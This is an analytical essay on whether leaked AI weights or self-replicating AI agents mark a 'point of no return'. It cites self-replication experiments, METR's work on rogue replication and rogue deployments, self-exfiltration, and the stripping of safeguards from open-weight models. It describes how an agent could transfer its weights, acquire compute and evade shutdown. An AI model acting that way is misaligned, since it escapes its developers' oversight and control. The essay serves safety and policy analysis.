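# Leaked AI weights and self-maintaining AI agents: two meanings of "copies cannot be recalled"

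## Two meanings of "copies cannot be recalled" and the argument built on them

Some writers on AI safety hold that the world would pass a point of no return if an AI system copied itself beyond its developer's control, because nobody could then recall the copies. If they are right, governments and companies have to prevent this, since no clean-up afterwards would be complete. But "copies cannot be recalled" can mean two things. It can mean that a file has reached so many disks that some copy will always exist, or that a program is running on computers it found for itself and starts new copies whenever somebody shuts old ones down. These situations are very different, so evidence about the first is poor evidence about the second.

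### Weights, harnesses and agents

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Running the model means using a computer to combine the weights with a piece of text and calculate a continuation. The file does nothing while it sits on a disk. Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Running the model requires more powerful hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran it on an A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and ran a related model with 122 billion weights on two of the newer H100 processors.

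A model by itself can only take in text and produce text. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the commands in its output (such as opening a page or running a program) and feeds the results back in. A model with a harness is an agent. According to Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade, an agent that copied itself would have to transfer the weights, the harness and the prompt, which is the text that sets the agent's task. The new machine would also need an inference server, the software that loads the weights and answers the harness's calls.

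Their experiments tracked each attempt through eight milestones, and the last four separate steps that people loosely call "copying". The agent finds the weights on its own machine, transfers them to the new one, starts an inference server there, and gets a response from the new model. Only a response counted as a successful replication. An attempt that stopped after the transfer would leave tens of gigabytes of weights on the new machine's disk but no model running there.

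Access to a model's weights depends on its developer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model such as Qwen3.6-27B. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers that they or their suppliers control, and customers' software sends requests to those servers. An agent that uses a model in this way is called a hosted agent. Its harness may run on a user's laptop, but the model runs in the provider's data centre, and the provider can switch it off. When Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, neither model could transfer its own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model on the target machine instead.

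Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. A spy, an employee or, in principle, the model itself could do it. Much as with an open release, copies then exist where the developer cannot delete them, though this does not mean that anyone is running them.

### The persistence claim and the self-maintenance claim

The persistence claim is that once weights have been released or stolen, some copy of the file will always exist. Copying a file costs almost nothing, the copy is as good as the original, and its owner need not tell anyone about it. Full deletion requires every holder to comply. If a thousand people have downloaded a model and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it on request, the probability that no copy survives is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real holders would probably be less likely to comply. The claim is close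 to certain for a popular open-weight model, but weaker when police catch a lone thief within hours, because a copy's survival then depends on what one person did with the file in that time.

The self-maintenance claim is that once a self-maintaining agent is loose, nobody can fully remove it. Such an agent obtains its own computing power, replaces the copies it loses and adapts to attempts at removal, all without human help. Researchers call the underlying ability autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Cheap storage hardly matters here, because running copies need processors, electricity and usually a network connection, all of which somebody owns. The outcome depends on the growth rate, which is the share of running copies that replication adds each day, and the removal rate, which is the share that defenders shut down each day. If a hundred copies are running, and replication adds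 ten in a day while defenders shut down fifteen, ninety-five are left, and at those rates the population eventually dies out. If replication adds fifteen and defenders shut down ten, the population grows until it runs short of computers.

Air and colleagues' description of the defenders' task fits the self-maintenance claim. They write that an agent that spreads by itself has no single point at which to contain it, so "every copy must be disabled". Disabling every running copy is easier than destroying every copy of a file, because a running program uses resources, while a stored file need not be connected to anything. It is still hard, since the whole population could grow back from one running copy that defenders miss.

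### What recall would consist of

The term "recall" comes from the handling of products such as faulty cars and contaminated food, where a manufacturer asks for a known number of items back. For AI systems, the equivalent depends on what has been released or leaked and where the model runs.

| Case | What is beyond the developer's control | What "recall" would consist of |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is out | Nothing: the weights and all running copies are on servers the developer controls | No recall is necessary; the developer stops the run or withdraws the model |
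| Weights are out but inert | Copies of the file, which nobody is running | Finding and deleting every copy, including those on drives with no network connection |
| A hosted agent is loose | The harness, on outside machines; the model still runs on the provider's servers | The provider stops answering the agent's requests; owners of the outside machines then clean up what it left there |
| An agent is loose on weights it carries or can download | The harness, the weights and the computers that run them | Shutting down every running copy, and also preventing anyone or anything from starting new ones from stored or public weights |

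A hosted agent may do a lot of damage while it is loose, but it depends on its provider at every step. To stop it, the provider has to identify the agent's requests, which could take time if the agent is using stolen accounts, and then refuse them. Without the model, the harness on the outside machines can do little harm.

That holds only if the agent has not already set up something more durable. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was a hosted agent, and in its successful runs it left a working Qwen model on the target machine that would have kept running even if Anthropic had then cut off Claude. So a hosted agent can lead to the harder case within one session, though the model left running is a different and possibly weaker one.

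In most of the successful runs, the agent copied its weights from the machine it was already on. In a smaller fraction, it worked out unprompted that the same model was available from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and downloaded it from there. Removing a model from such a site would hinder an agent that relies on downloads, but would not affect a copy that already has the file and therefore, in the researchers' words, "has no external dependencies once the transfer completes".

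Anyone who holds the inert weights can also start a new agent from them later, even after defenders have removed all the earlier ones. This is called reseeding. Shutting down every running copy would end an outbreak, but because of reseeding it would not by itself rule out another (see the second half of the table's last entry).

Other writers have also tried to classify AI escapes since they became news in 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut fears that without such distinctions, people will overreact in some ways and underreact in others. His running example is the attack on Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI traced to its own models in July, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In October, he judged that AI systems had already broken in and broken out, but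 that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

Sourbut defines breaking in as gaining unauthorised access to a computer by technical means or by trickery. He stresses that this is familiar, since criminals and software worms already do it. It causes trillions of dollars of damage a year, but he calls it largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching weaknesses. His categories do not match the rows of the table above, because they describe what an AI system did, while the table describes what somebody would have to remove afterwards. For example, an agent can break into a stranger's server while all of its weights stay on its developer's hardware. Such a break-in may be serious yet leave no copy to recall once the developer stops the run.

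Other schemes classify incidents for other purposes. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of the Institute for Security and Technology's scale for loss of control. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026), written for school technology offices, sorts the headlines by where the weakness lay, such as a hole the models found in their test environment or test machines that people had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Sorting by cause helps prevent the next incident, but two incidents with the same cause could differ completely in what they left behind.

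### How the red-line statements put it

In this debate, a red line is a limit that AI systems must not cross without explicit permission, and sometimes not even with it. Self-copying has been a proposed red line since at least March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, held its second session in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 signatories to the session's joint statement. They included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

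IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, and the one on replication forbids any AI system to copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The statement gives no reason specific to copying. Its preamble refers to catastrophic or even existential risks from misuse and loss of control, but the statement doesn't mention whether anyone could recall a copy. It also doesn't specify what kind of copy is meant. A system would cross the line by saving its weights to an outside disk or by starting a second running instance of itself.

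The same statement is more exact about governance. The signatories ask for national registration of the largest models, so that governments have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". This wording distinguishes distributing the file from running the system. The drafters could have made the same distinction in the red line, but they did not need to, because it bans both kinds of copying regardless of which is permanent.

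The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line, alongside breaking into computer systems and enabling weapons of mass destruction. Its reason is that self-replication undermines human control. That is a reason to object to self-copying, but it doesn't show that self-copying is irreversible, because people can regain control after losing it.

The main text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines does not make the argument and never mentions self-copying. The organisers launched the Call on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with a press release titled *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to act "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". The quoted phrase makes a general claim about irreversibility,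 that people will find AI harder to control as it grows more capable. Whether that is true does not depend on what happens to any particular set of weights. The campaign separately lists examples of possible red lines, including a ban on self-replication without human authorisation and a ban on systems that nobody could immediately terminate. The second ban concerns running systems, since a file cannot be terminated.

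At the launch, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, said the aim was to "prevent large-scale, potentially irreversible risks before they happen" (quoted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). Irreversibility is the reason for acting early in this remark, but he does not specify there what would be irreversible.

Segerie had been more specific the year before in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), where he wrote that "we are approaching a point of no return" and placed that point at the arrival of AI that can replicate and adapt by itself. In his view, AI development is very positive overall until then, but afterwards it is too late because natural selection favours AI over humans. This reasoning supports the self-maintenance claim, since selection acts on things that reproduce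 and vary, and a stored file does neither. In the same passage, however, he calls open source a severe threat and asks for a non-proliferation treaty, and both concerns are about files. They connect to his argument about replication if open weights supply the material that a self-replicating agent would run on. That is reasonable, but it is a separate claim that needs its own defence. Segerie later commented that current systems were not yet capable enough to replicate at full scale on the internet, so he treats at least part of the matter as a factual question whose answer can change.

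*AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason for drawing red lines early: "We may cross the point of no return without realizing it". The agenda anticipates neither a sudden jump in ability nor a big warning shot. The quoted warning fits both meanings, since a thief could copy weights without the developer noticing, and an agent could become able to sustain itself some time before anyone tested for it.

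The persistence meaning appears more in popular writing than in the formal statements. Rachelandthecity (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Both Lost Control of Their AI in July*, describes several open-weight models that run without a data centre, from the hard drive of a Windows PC she bought for games. She mentions them in an essay opposing the push to halt AI development, a position close to the opposite of what the red-line campaigns want. Someone who accepts that files already released cannot be recalled could conclude either that no more should be released or that it is too late to bother with limits.

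### The argument and its equivocation

None of these texts sets out the point-of-no-return argument in full. Put together from its scattered parts, it runs like this:

1. Nobody can undo the event.
2. After the event, harm continues or grows without any further human decision.
3. Later defence cannot keep that harm tolerable.
4. So people must prevent the event beforehand.

Irreversibility alone would not support the conclusion, since a published cookbook cannot be recalled either and people do not object to that. The second premise limits the argument to permanent processes, as opposed to permanent facts, and the third limits it to processes that people cannot live with. Computer crime shows why the third premise is necessary. Nobody expects to abolish it and new attacks keep coming, yet Sourbut describes its yearly cost of trillions of dollars as largely manageable. Even with all three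 premises, the conclusion assumes that prevention is possible and that its burdens are smaller than the harm it averts. Most people would accept this if the harm were catastrophic, but might not if it were only a nuisance.

Suppose first that "the event" is the release or theft of weights. Premise 1 is then nearly certain wherever the file has spread widely, for the reason given in the deletion arithmetic, but premise 2 has no support. Before the file can do harm, somebody has to find a suitable computer, start an inference server, attach a harness if the model is to act as an agent, and set it a task. Each step requires a further human decision, and a law, a price or a defender might prevent it. Among thousands of holders, somebody may well be bound to take all these steps, but the permanence of the file doesn't establish that. It is a prediction about people, and it needs evidence about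 who holds the file, what they want and what the model would enable them to do.

If "the event" is instead the escape of a self-maintaining agent, Premise 2 is much easier to support, because such an agent by definition keeps running without anyone deciding that it should. (The definition guarantees continued activity but not harm. An agent that did honest freelance work to pay its server bills would also be self-maintaining, whereas one that stole computing power would do harm merely by continuing to run.) Premise 1, however, is no longer nearly certain. Whether defenders can remove every running copy depends on how quickly the agent spreads, how quickly they find it, whether it can change faster than their methods do, and whether somebody reseeds it. The answer could differ between agents and could change within a few years. Answering it requires evidence from laboratory tests, real incidents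 and the history of computer worms, which an argument about how easily files can be copied cannot replace.

The fallacy is to take premise 1 from the file and premise 2 from the agent. It is easy to miss in ordinary prose: "If an AI copies itself onto the internet, we will never find all the copies. It will go on acquiring resources and defending itself. So we get only one chance to stop it." The first sentence is safe if "copies" means files, but the second describes a running agent. A listener who accepts each in turn will feel that the conclusion follows, because "copy" can mean either a stored file or a running program. But knowing that one thing is permanent and another acts by itself does not show that anything is both. The argument requires a single event that satisfies both premises, and nobody has produced one.

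Smallpox still exists in storage but no longer circulates. Two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, hold the virus, and nobody has caught the disease in the wild since 1977. It is unclear whether AI could also remain in storage without circulating, because leaked weights, unlike the virus, can be downloaded and run on rented computers.

The conclusion could still be true despite the fallacy, because several better arguments support it. One keeps premise 1 but replaces premise 2 with the prediction that some holders of the permanent leaked file will use it to do lasting harm. Another keeps premise 2 and tries to show from evidence that defenders would fail to remove the agent. A third argues that the permanent file would make the agent permanent too if people or programs kept restarting agents from stored weights faster than defenders could suppress them. A sceptic can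 accept much of this and still reject premise 3 by arguing that people already live with many things they have never managed to get rid of.

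## The view that leaked weights are already a point of no return

On one view, the point of no return is the leak or release itself, before anybody has run the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that open-weight models can spread "quickly and irreversibly", and they compare two OpenAI models to show why this matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version excessively flattered people and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to the old one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded would still work.

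In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open weights come with "no undo button". They want safety assurances for powerful open releases "before the window for meaningful intervention closes", a phrase that appeared two months later in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, about AI as a whole.

Neither group calls a release a point of no return, and both want to make open models safer rather than abolish them. People who hold the full view agree with both groups that nobody can withdraw the file, and also predict that, with so many holders, someone will use it to do serious harm.

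### Why nobody can withdraw the file

Every copy of the weights is as good as the original, so anyone who has one can pass it on. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent let people do this without storing the weights in one central place. To share a large file, someone publishes a torrent, a small file that lists a checksum for each piece of the large one. Downloaders fetch pieces from one another and use the checksums to confirm that each piece is exact. Deleting a web page that links to the torrent makes the weights harder to find but doesn't remove them from the disks of people who have downloaded them.

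The developer also has no connection to the downloaded copies, so it cannot monitor their use or replace them as it could with a hosted model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the British government coordinated with experts from 30 countries, concludes that nobody can roll back all the copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates.

A company can withdraw a hosted model from every user, but it cannot do so with a model whose weights are public. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide.

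### Meta's attempt to withdraw LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with roughly 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link "quickly proliferated across the internet". The model was soon available through several torrents. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Within days, 4chan members claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

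Meta also tried to get the file taken down. On 6 March it sent requests to Hugging Face, which complied. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl. The repository held a script that downloaded the weights from somewhere else, so removing every copy of it would not have removed the weights themselves. GitHub acted the next day. Because the notice alleged that most copies of the repository also infringed, GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories.

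According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, GitHub restored the material after the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect it, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed some commercial use.

The takedowns made LLaMA somewhat harder to find on two cooperative websites, in one case only briefly. They don't show what a determined effort could have achieved, because Meta soon stopped trying and then changed its policy. They are better evidence of how quickly a developer must act, since Meta's first recorded request came three days after the link was posted and was already too late.

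Microsoft acted faster a year later but still could not recall its model. In April 2024 its researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, then deleted them within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". However, a public release by a famous company puts weights in far more hands than a theft by someone who keeps them private.

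### Non-decommissionability and the loss of safeguards

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists "non-decommissionability", the inability to permanently retire a system from service, as a separate risk. The entry states that once weights are public, whether through a release or a security breach, the developer cannot decommission the model because it no longer controls the model or its use. The catalogue also suggests that developers vet users and bind them by terms of service before sharing weights, but adds that such agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised distribution. LLaMA's weights leaked a week after Meta announced the model, even though Meta had vetted its users.

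The entry is about the developer's power to shut a system down, and other people may still have that power. The later *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) makes this clearer by warning that developers will in effect be unable to shut down systems "that others build using those model weights". The owner of the computer running such a system could still shut it down, and so could a court or the police if they knew where it was. Non-decommissionability therefore supports the persistence claim but leaves the self-maintenance claim open.

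The developer loses control over how the model behaves, as well as the power to retire it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and providers of hosted models add filters that check inputs and outputs. Someone who holds the weights can leave out the filters and alter the model itself. Özcan and colleagues write that this takes minimal cost and effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. They add that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These harms have already happened without self-maintaining agents.

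Licences are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

### The answer to "a file does nothing"

People who hold this view accept that weights harm nobody until someone runs them, but they expect that someone will. Some people have already been willing to give an agent destructive goals. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity and attain immortality. It did no serious damage, and OpenAI could have cut it off because it ran on a hosted model.

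Suppose that 10,000 people hold the weights, and that each independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever launching a harmful agent with them. Each holder has a 99.9 per cent chance of never doing so, but the chance that none of the 10,000 ever does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 99.995 per cent.

In general, if there are N holders and each has a small chance p, the chance of at least one launch is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). It depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of launches, which is ten in the example. Neither of the example's two numbers comes from data, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change:

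| Number of holders | Each has a 1-in-1,000 chance | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 63% |

For a popular open-weight model, the bottom row may be the most realistic. A model with three million downloads a month probably has far more than 10,000 holders, though it may have fewer than three million because companies' automated systems may download the same file repeatedly. For weights that a spy agency has stolen and kept to itself, even the top row may be too high. The agency has a strong motive to use the model, but also a motive to keep it from spreading.

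The individual chance is much harder to estimate. It combines the wish to do harm, the skill to set up an agent, access to hardware and the ability of the model to carry out the task. It also needs a period of time. The example says "ever", and this is where the permanence of the file matters, because holders and everyone they pass it to have years in which to change their minds. (Whether an old model becomes more or less dangerous over those years is disputed.)

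The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this argument because the holders, though they differ in character, all have the same file. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that the model is too weak to drive a harmful agent and a one-in-ten chance that it is good enough, in which case each holder has a 1-in-100 chance of launching one. Each holder's overall chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one launch falls from 99.995 per cent to 10 per cent, and adding more holders cannot raise it above that. If the model is good enough, about a hundred launches are expected instead of ten. Testing what a model can do is therefore more useful here than counting its holders more accurately.

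Holders may also influence one another. News of one launch might inspire imitators, or it might bring a crackdown that deters them. Either would change how many launches follow the first, but not the chance of a first launch.

### Law, defence and the size of the harm

Critics point out that a person must still decide to launch each copy, and that laws can restrict people even when they can't control the files. Khawam accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to look to the firms that provide access to models. A large model also needs expensive processors, which most people who want to run one have to rent.

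Even if laws and watchful companies stopped nine in ten of the expected launches in the original example, one would still be expected, and the chance of at least one launch would be 63 per cent. Stopping ninety-nine in a hundred would reduce that chance to 9.5 per cent, but few criminal laws are that effective.

This reply assumes that a single launch is enough to cause a catastrophe, and usually it is not. ChaosGPT counts as a launch, and nothing came of it. If only one launch in 1,000 overwhelmed the defences, ten expected launches would carry about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which might be unacceptable but is far from certainty. To show that catastrophe is nearly certain, holders of the view would have to show that a typical launched agent does damage that defenders cannot contain. For an agent that spreads, this means arguing that defenders could not remove it. The argument would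 then depend on the self-maintenance claim, and the leaked file would be one way for the agent to get started.

People who hold the view can avoid this problem by choosing a different harm. Özcan and colleagues worry that future models will help moderately skilled people create new pathogens. Someone who wanted that help would need the model only briefly and with little computing power, and shutting it down afterwards would not undo the result. This seems to me the strongest case for the view, because the permanence of the file matters and no agent has to survive for the harm to occur.

 

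But on this view, the danger would be just as great if no AI system had ever copied itself. This makes it an argument against releasing or losing certain weights, and it gives no special reason for a red line on self-copying.

Özcan and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence about the models released so far, which a great many people have, but little evidence about stronger ones.

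### Whether the view condemns every open release

If the sum justifies alarm about a leak, it justifies the same alarm about a deliberate release, which usually creates more holders. Some people accept this, as Segerie's call for a non-proliferation treaty suggests. Others take it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. Truth on the Market wants a healthy mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), though Anthropic keeps its own leading models' weights private. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, grants that users can often remove safeguards easily. But most of the capable open models are Chinese, and he would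 rather the United States build safer ones than let China dominate. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a broad consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release changes the danger compared with what is already available. This is a problem for the many-holders argument, because if 10,000 people already have an equally capable model, giving a second one to 10,000 others raises the chance of a launch by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The more likely a launch is after the first release, the less reason the argument gives to prevent the second. Any point of no return would therefore have to be the first time a model of a given ability gets out.

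That moment may not be far off for any closed model. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap stays that small, stealing a closed model's weights mostly makes its cyber capabilities available a few months before someone publishes an open model with similar ones. Losing those months could matter a great deal to defenders who are repairing software, but it is not a point of no return.

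Holders of the view can reply that this is a reason to restrain the publishers as well. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish a model of a kind another considers too dangerous to release. They propose a tiered system in which developers earn the right to publish weights by demonstrating safety, with stricter demands on more capable models. Casper and colleagues suggest technical measures that would fit such a system. Developers can filter the training data so that a model never learns certain things, which has worked fairly well for knowledge related to biological weapons. It is less clear that filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Developers can also offer partial access first and watch for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. Staged access does not help if the model is stolen, because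 the thief gets every ability that the developer had meant to keep behind a server.

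## The view that irreversibility begins with an agent that sustains itself

Other writers place the point of no return after the leak, when a self-maintaining agent escapes. They can defend premise 2 of the point-of-no-return argument fairly easily, but premise 1 is harder because they have to show that defenders would try to remove the agent and fail.

### Replication as an ability

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) gave the definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) that later writers have built on. An AI system has this ability to the extent that it can make money by itself, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use money or other resources to get more computing power. It must also be able to install its own weights and harness on new machines, improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing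 and try another.

The researchers deliberately left escape off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if the weights had already leaked. In that case the agent would not need to steal the weights, and whoever holds them may have trained the model further for harmful work. So their question about ARA concerns what happens after the leak, which is the event that worries people who hold the previous view.

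Kinniment and colleagues were concerned that nobody could put an upper limit on what a replicating system might do. A developer that runs every copy of a model knows roughly how many there are and how long each has been working. Once copies multiply outside the developer's control, they argue, people have to consider what the system could do with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The copies might pay for more copies, retrain themselves, get better at designing biological weapons, or simply carry out ransomware and blackmail on a huge scale. The paper does not calculate how many computers the copies could obtain, so the figure of millions is an assumption.

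In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues that the main question about misaligned models is whether they can steal their own weights. Replication skills matter only once a model is outside its developer's control, whether through exfiltration or deliberate release. A model that could run a profitable business from rented servers poses little risk of uncontrolled replication while its developer keeps it properly contained. Leike also expects replication to be easier than escape, because many more people could do the tasks it involves than could steal a leading model's weights. If he is right, a model capable of escaping could probably also sustain itself afterwards.

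The two positions are compatible. The chance that a self-maintaining agent gets loose is the chance that the weights get out multiplied by the chance that an agent using them can then sustain itself. A published model's weights are already out, so the total depends only on the second chance. If a guarded model has, say, a 1-in-100 chance of getting out, the total is 1 in 100 even if the agent is certain to sustain itself, and better security may be the easiest way to lower it.

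Leike's comparison with people is less convincing. Many people can rent a server and find freelance work, but far fewer could do so for years while banks, cloud companies and the police were looking for them, as an escaped agent might have to.

Leike also only partly supports this view. He calls exfiltration "likely impossible to reverse", which is the persistence claim, but his expectations of the escaped model are fairly modest. It might settle into an economic niche that pays its cloud bills, possibly through crime, and cause "a lot of chaos and harm" without necessarily causing a catastrophe. He places the irreversibility at the leak itself and thinks the model's abilities determine how much harm follows.

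### Surviving when somebody objects

Definitions of replication differ in whether they assume someone is trying to stop the agent. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition, which concerns progress towards "surviving autonomously in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". An agent could do well by this standard and still be shut down as soon as somebody complained about it. The 2023 definition does not mention opponents, although an agent that changes strategy when its first one fails would cope better with them.

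METR, the testing organisation where the 2023 team worked, now uses a stricter idea it calls rogue replication. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defines this as the ability to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of" the resources that AI systems need to operate independently of humans. Only this definition describes an agent that fits the self-maintenance claim.

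An episode of this kind would start when an agent escaped through a flaw in its developer's systems or persuaded an employee to help, or when a person deliberately launched one on stolen or public weights. The agent would then have to rent or steal computers, install itself on them and obtain enough money or stolen computing power to keep running. If it had a surplus, it could start more copies. Throughout, it would have to avoid the attention of everyone with a reason to shut it down. METR sees this as much of the difficulty, and expects an agent that has to evade law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams to need "significant robustness and reliability at much more complex operations".

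METR treats rogue replication as one of two precursors to an AI takeover, the other being AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. If a model can do neither, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, though it allows that there may be other paths. Calling replication a precursor is a weaker claim than calling it a point of no return, since people might still stop a takeover after replication has begun.

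METR used a general measure of ability, not a replication test, to judge how close a model was to rogue replication. It estimated the model's time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was about 2 hours 42 minutes. An aggressive projection gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought even 20 hours would be too little for rogue replication. A general measure covers skills that nobody thought to put in a replication test. But nobody works against the agent during a software benchmark, so it takes judgement to infer from the results whether the agent could survive among hostile humans. METR argued that this gap made its conclusion safer, because agents usually do worse in messy real settings. The forecast covered only six months, which have passed.

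Companies have also changed how they treat the ability. Air and colleagues note that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a tracked capability requiring safeguards. A commenter on Segerie's essay about ARA argues that researchers introduced it mainly as a benchmark, because it roughly correlates with other dangers and is easier to measure. The commenter adds that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, regretted how much people had come to treat ARA as a threat in its own right. This account of his view is second-hand, and the paper does describe populations of copies as dangerous in themselves. Still, a company could drop the test for practical reasons without deciding that the threat is small.

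An agent can also run without permission while staying on its developer's systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have kept such a deployment going if the company had made a high-priority effort to shut it down. On the view in this section, a rogue deployment becomes irreversible only when an effort of that kind would fail.

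### What an agent needs in order to last

"Self-maintaining" combines at least five abilities, and an agent that lacks one of them fails in its own way.

A self-sustaining agent first needs compute. If it cannot get new machines, it stops running once the owners of its current ones switch them off. How much compute it needs depends on the model. One processor was enough for Qwen3.6-27B, but Air and colleagues warn that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. This counts against the more alarming scenarios, because the models best able to avoid detection may also be the hardest to find hardware for.

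Unless the agent steals its machines, it needs an income. Segerie supposes that a processor costs a dollar an hour and asks whether an AI can continuously earn that much. If it can, he writes, something like exponential growth follows, though he expects the number of AIs to level off eventually. How fast an agent can copy itself depends heavily on its surplus. If every new copy requires a month's rent in advance, about $720, an agent that earns $1.10 an hour keeps ten cents of it and needs 300 days to pay for a copy. An agent that earns $2 an hour needs 30 days.

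Competition could shrink that surplus. Another commenter on Segerie's essay points out that companies will run similar agents for profit, which lowers the price of AI services and raises the price of compute until the two meet. Independent agents would then go broke, because they have no edge over the companies' agents and have the added expense of hiding. This argument applies to agents that do honest work. It applies less to fraud, where the companies' agents are not supposed to compete, and not at all to an agent that takes over other people's processors and pays no rent. But theft gives the owner of each machine a reason to look for the agent.

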